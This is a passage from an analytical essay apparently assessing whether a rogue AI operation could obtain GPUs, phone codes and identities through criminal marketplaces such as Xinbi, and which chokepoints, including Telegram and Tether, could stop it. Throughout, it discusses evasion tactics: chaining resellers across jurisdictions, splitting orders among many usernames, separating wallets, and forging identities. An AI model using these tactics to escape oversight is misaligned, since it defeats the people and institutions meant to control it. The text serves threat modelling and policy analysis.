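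The fifth premise therefore depends on the operation's largest expense. It holds easily for an operation that runs a cheap model and buys phone codes and a few identities. It often fails for one that must buy GPUs on a criminal market. Such an operation would do better to put its effort into false identities good enough to pass a lawful supplier's checks.

### Sellers need banks and hosts too

The sellers in criminal markets depend on the same gatekeepers as everyone else. MaxiDed's merchants rented from ordinary hosting companies, and mules hold accounts at real banks. Xinbi's merchants took payment in a stablecoin that its issuer could freeze. An operation that buys from these sellers adds a middleman, but the gatekeepers can still act.

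The reply is that this middleman is useful because he has already found a host or a bank that will tolerate him, he spreads the cost of takedowns over many customers, and the gatekeeper who closes his account never learns about the AI. He can also add more intermediaries. Europol describes criminals leasing servers through several companies in several countries, so that each legal request reaches only the next company in the chain. The last company may have deleted its records by the time investigators reach it. Some groups now own their hardware, so no outside host can receive a request.

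Each reseller takes a share, as MaxiDed did, so even where an operation can route around the chokepoints, it pays more. The objection is stronger for small operations than for large ones. If a host closes a reseller's account, an operation with one server loses a prepaid month. An operation that uses most of a reseller's capacity is hit by nearly every takedown the reseller suffers, so it gets little protection for the markup.

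### Human witnesses return

Buying a service also brings back the people whom automation removed. A seller can inform on or cheat a customer, or get arrested and hand over years of records, as happened with MaxiDed's database. Sellers are more dangerous to the operation than the hired courier discussed earlier because they deal with it repeatedly and keep records.

Suppose one seller in a hundred works for the police or later gives them his records. An operation that deals with ten sellers has about a 10% chance of meeting at least one such seller, and an operation that deals with a hundred has a 63% chance. The 100-instance operation in the worked example replaces about five accounts a day, so it would reach a hundred sellers in 20 days if it used a new one for each account. It could use the same few sellers instead, but each would then know much more about it.

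An operation could survive exposure. As with a courier, separate wallets and accounts limit what any one seller can reveal, and no seller can name a leader because the operation has none. But the public ledger weakens this separation, because investigators may be able to trace wallets with a common source of funds and so get from one part of the operation to the next.

The operation is also exposed to its suppliers' other problems. Robinson's RUSI commentary puts the number of trafficked people held in scam compounds at about 300,000, and these compounds are the markets' main customers. Anyone who escapes can describe the merchants that the compound used, some of whom may also supply the AI. An operation that buys a handful of accounts a year can tolerate this risk, but each purchase adds to the chance of exposure, and software can't reduce that chance to zero. For an operation that buys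 daily, human witnesses are therefore probably the strongest of the objections.

### Large orders

A big buyer attracts attention from other criminals as much as from the police. At October's price, the 100-instance operation would spend about $53,000 a day on chips. Sales of all criminal components on the eight markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied came to about $8.5 million over six years, and the operation would spend that much in about 160 days. Just under 10% of the sellers (174) made 80% of the revenue, so a large new buyer would soon have dealt with most of the important ones and pushed up their prices.

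The guarantee markets are much bigger. The same $53,000 was only 0.15% of Xinbi's daily trade of $35 million, so nobody watching the whole market would notice it. The merchant would notice, because the order would equal a day's business for seven average merchants, at about $7,600 each if the trade were spread evenly over 4,600 vendors.

An agent can divide its order among dozens of usernames more easily than a gang can, since one model can keep up many conversations at once. But each new username starts without a reputation, and merchants may distrust it or ask for payment in advance. This objection matters little for an operation with a few instances. It becomes serious at around a hundred instances if the operation buys its computing power on criminal markets, and only at a much larger scale if it buys just phone codes and identities.

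### Marketplaces as new chokepoints

Escrow works best when many traders trust the same middleman, so criminal trade tends to concentrate in a few places, much as lawful payments concentrate at Visa. Huione, Tudou and Xinbi together handled around $70 billion, and all three relied on Telegram to host their shops and Tether to process payments. An AI that avoids a dozen lawful gatekeepers by buying from one guarantee market may still depend on three chokepoints, namely the market itself, Telegram and Tether.

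The usual reply is that dozens of similar markets can replace one that closes, and events in the month after Huione's closure support this. The authorities have also taken only a small part of the money. The $52.8 million they seized in September was about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. Xinbi had been preparing to leave its suppliers, too. From about June 2025 it began moving merchants to an encrypted messaging app made in Singapore and launched its own payment app. After Tether froze its wallets, it announced a switch to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. The US Treasury sanctioned the makers of both apps.

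Closing a single market therefore delays a rogue operation of any size by a few weeks at most. Acting against Telegram and Tether would affect every market and every buyer at once, including an agent with one server. Robinson wants governments to require Telegram to remove all these marketplaces and Tether to freeze their wallets. Both companies have done so for particular markets, but Telegram stopped enforcing its ban for over a year, and neither has acted against the whole trade.

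Such a rule would have a drawback for investigators. Payments in Tether's stablecoin are visible on a public ledger, and Elliptic and TRM Labs could measure the move from Huione to Tudou because the merchants kept using the stablecoin. If pressure pushes merchants to private apps and tokens that nobody can freeze, police may find it harder to identify buyers, whether they are scam compounds or AIs.
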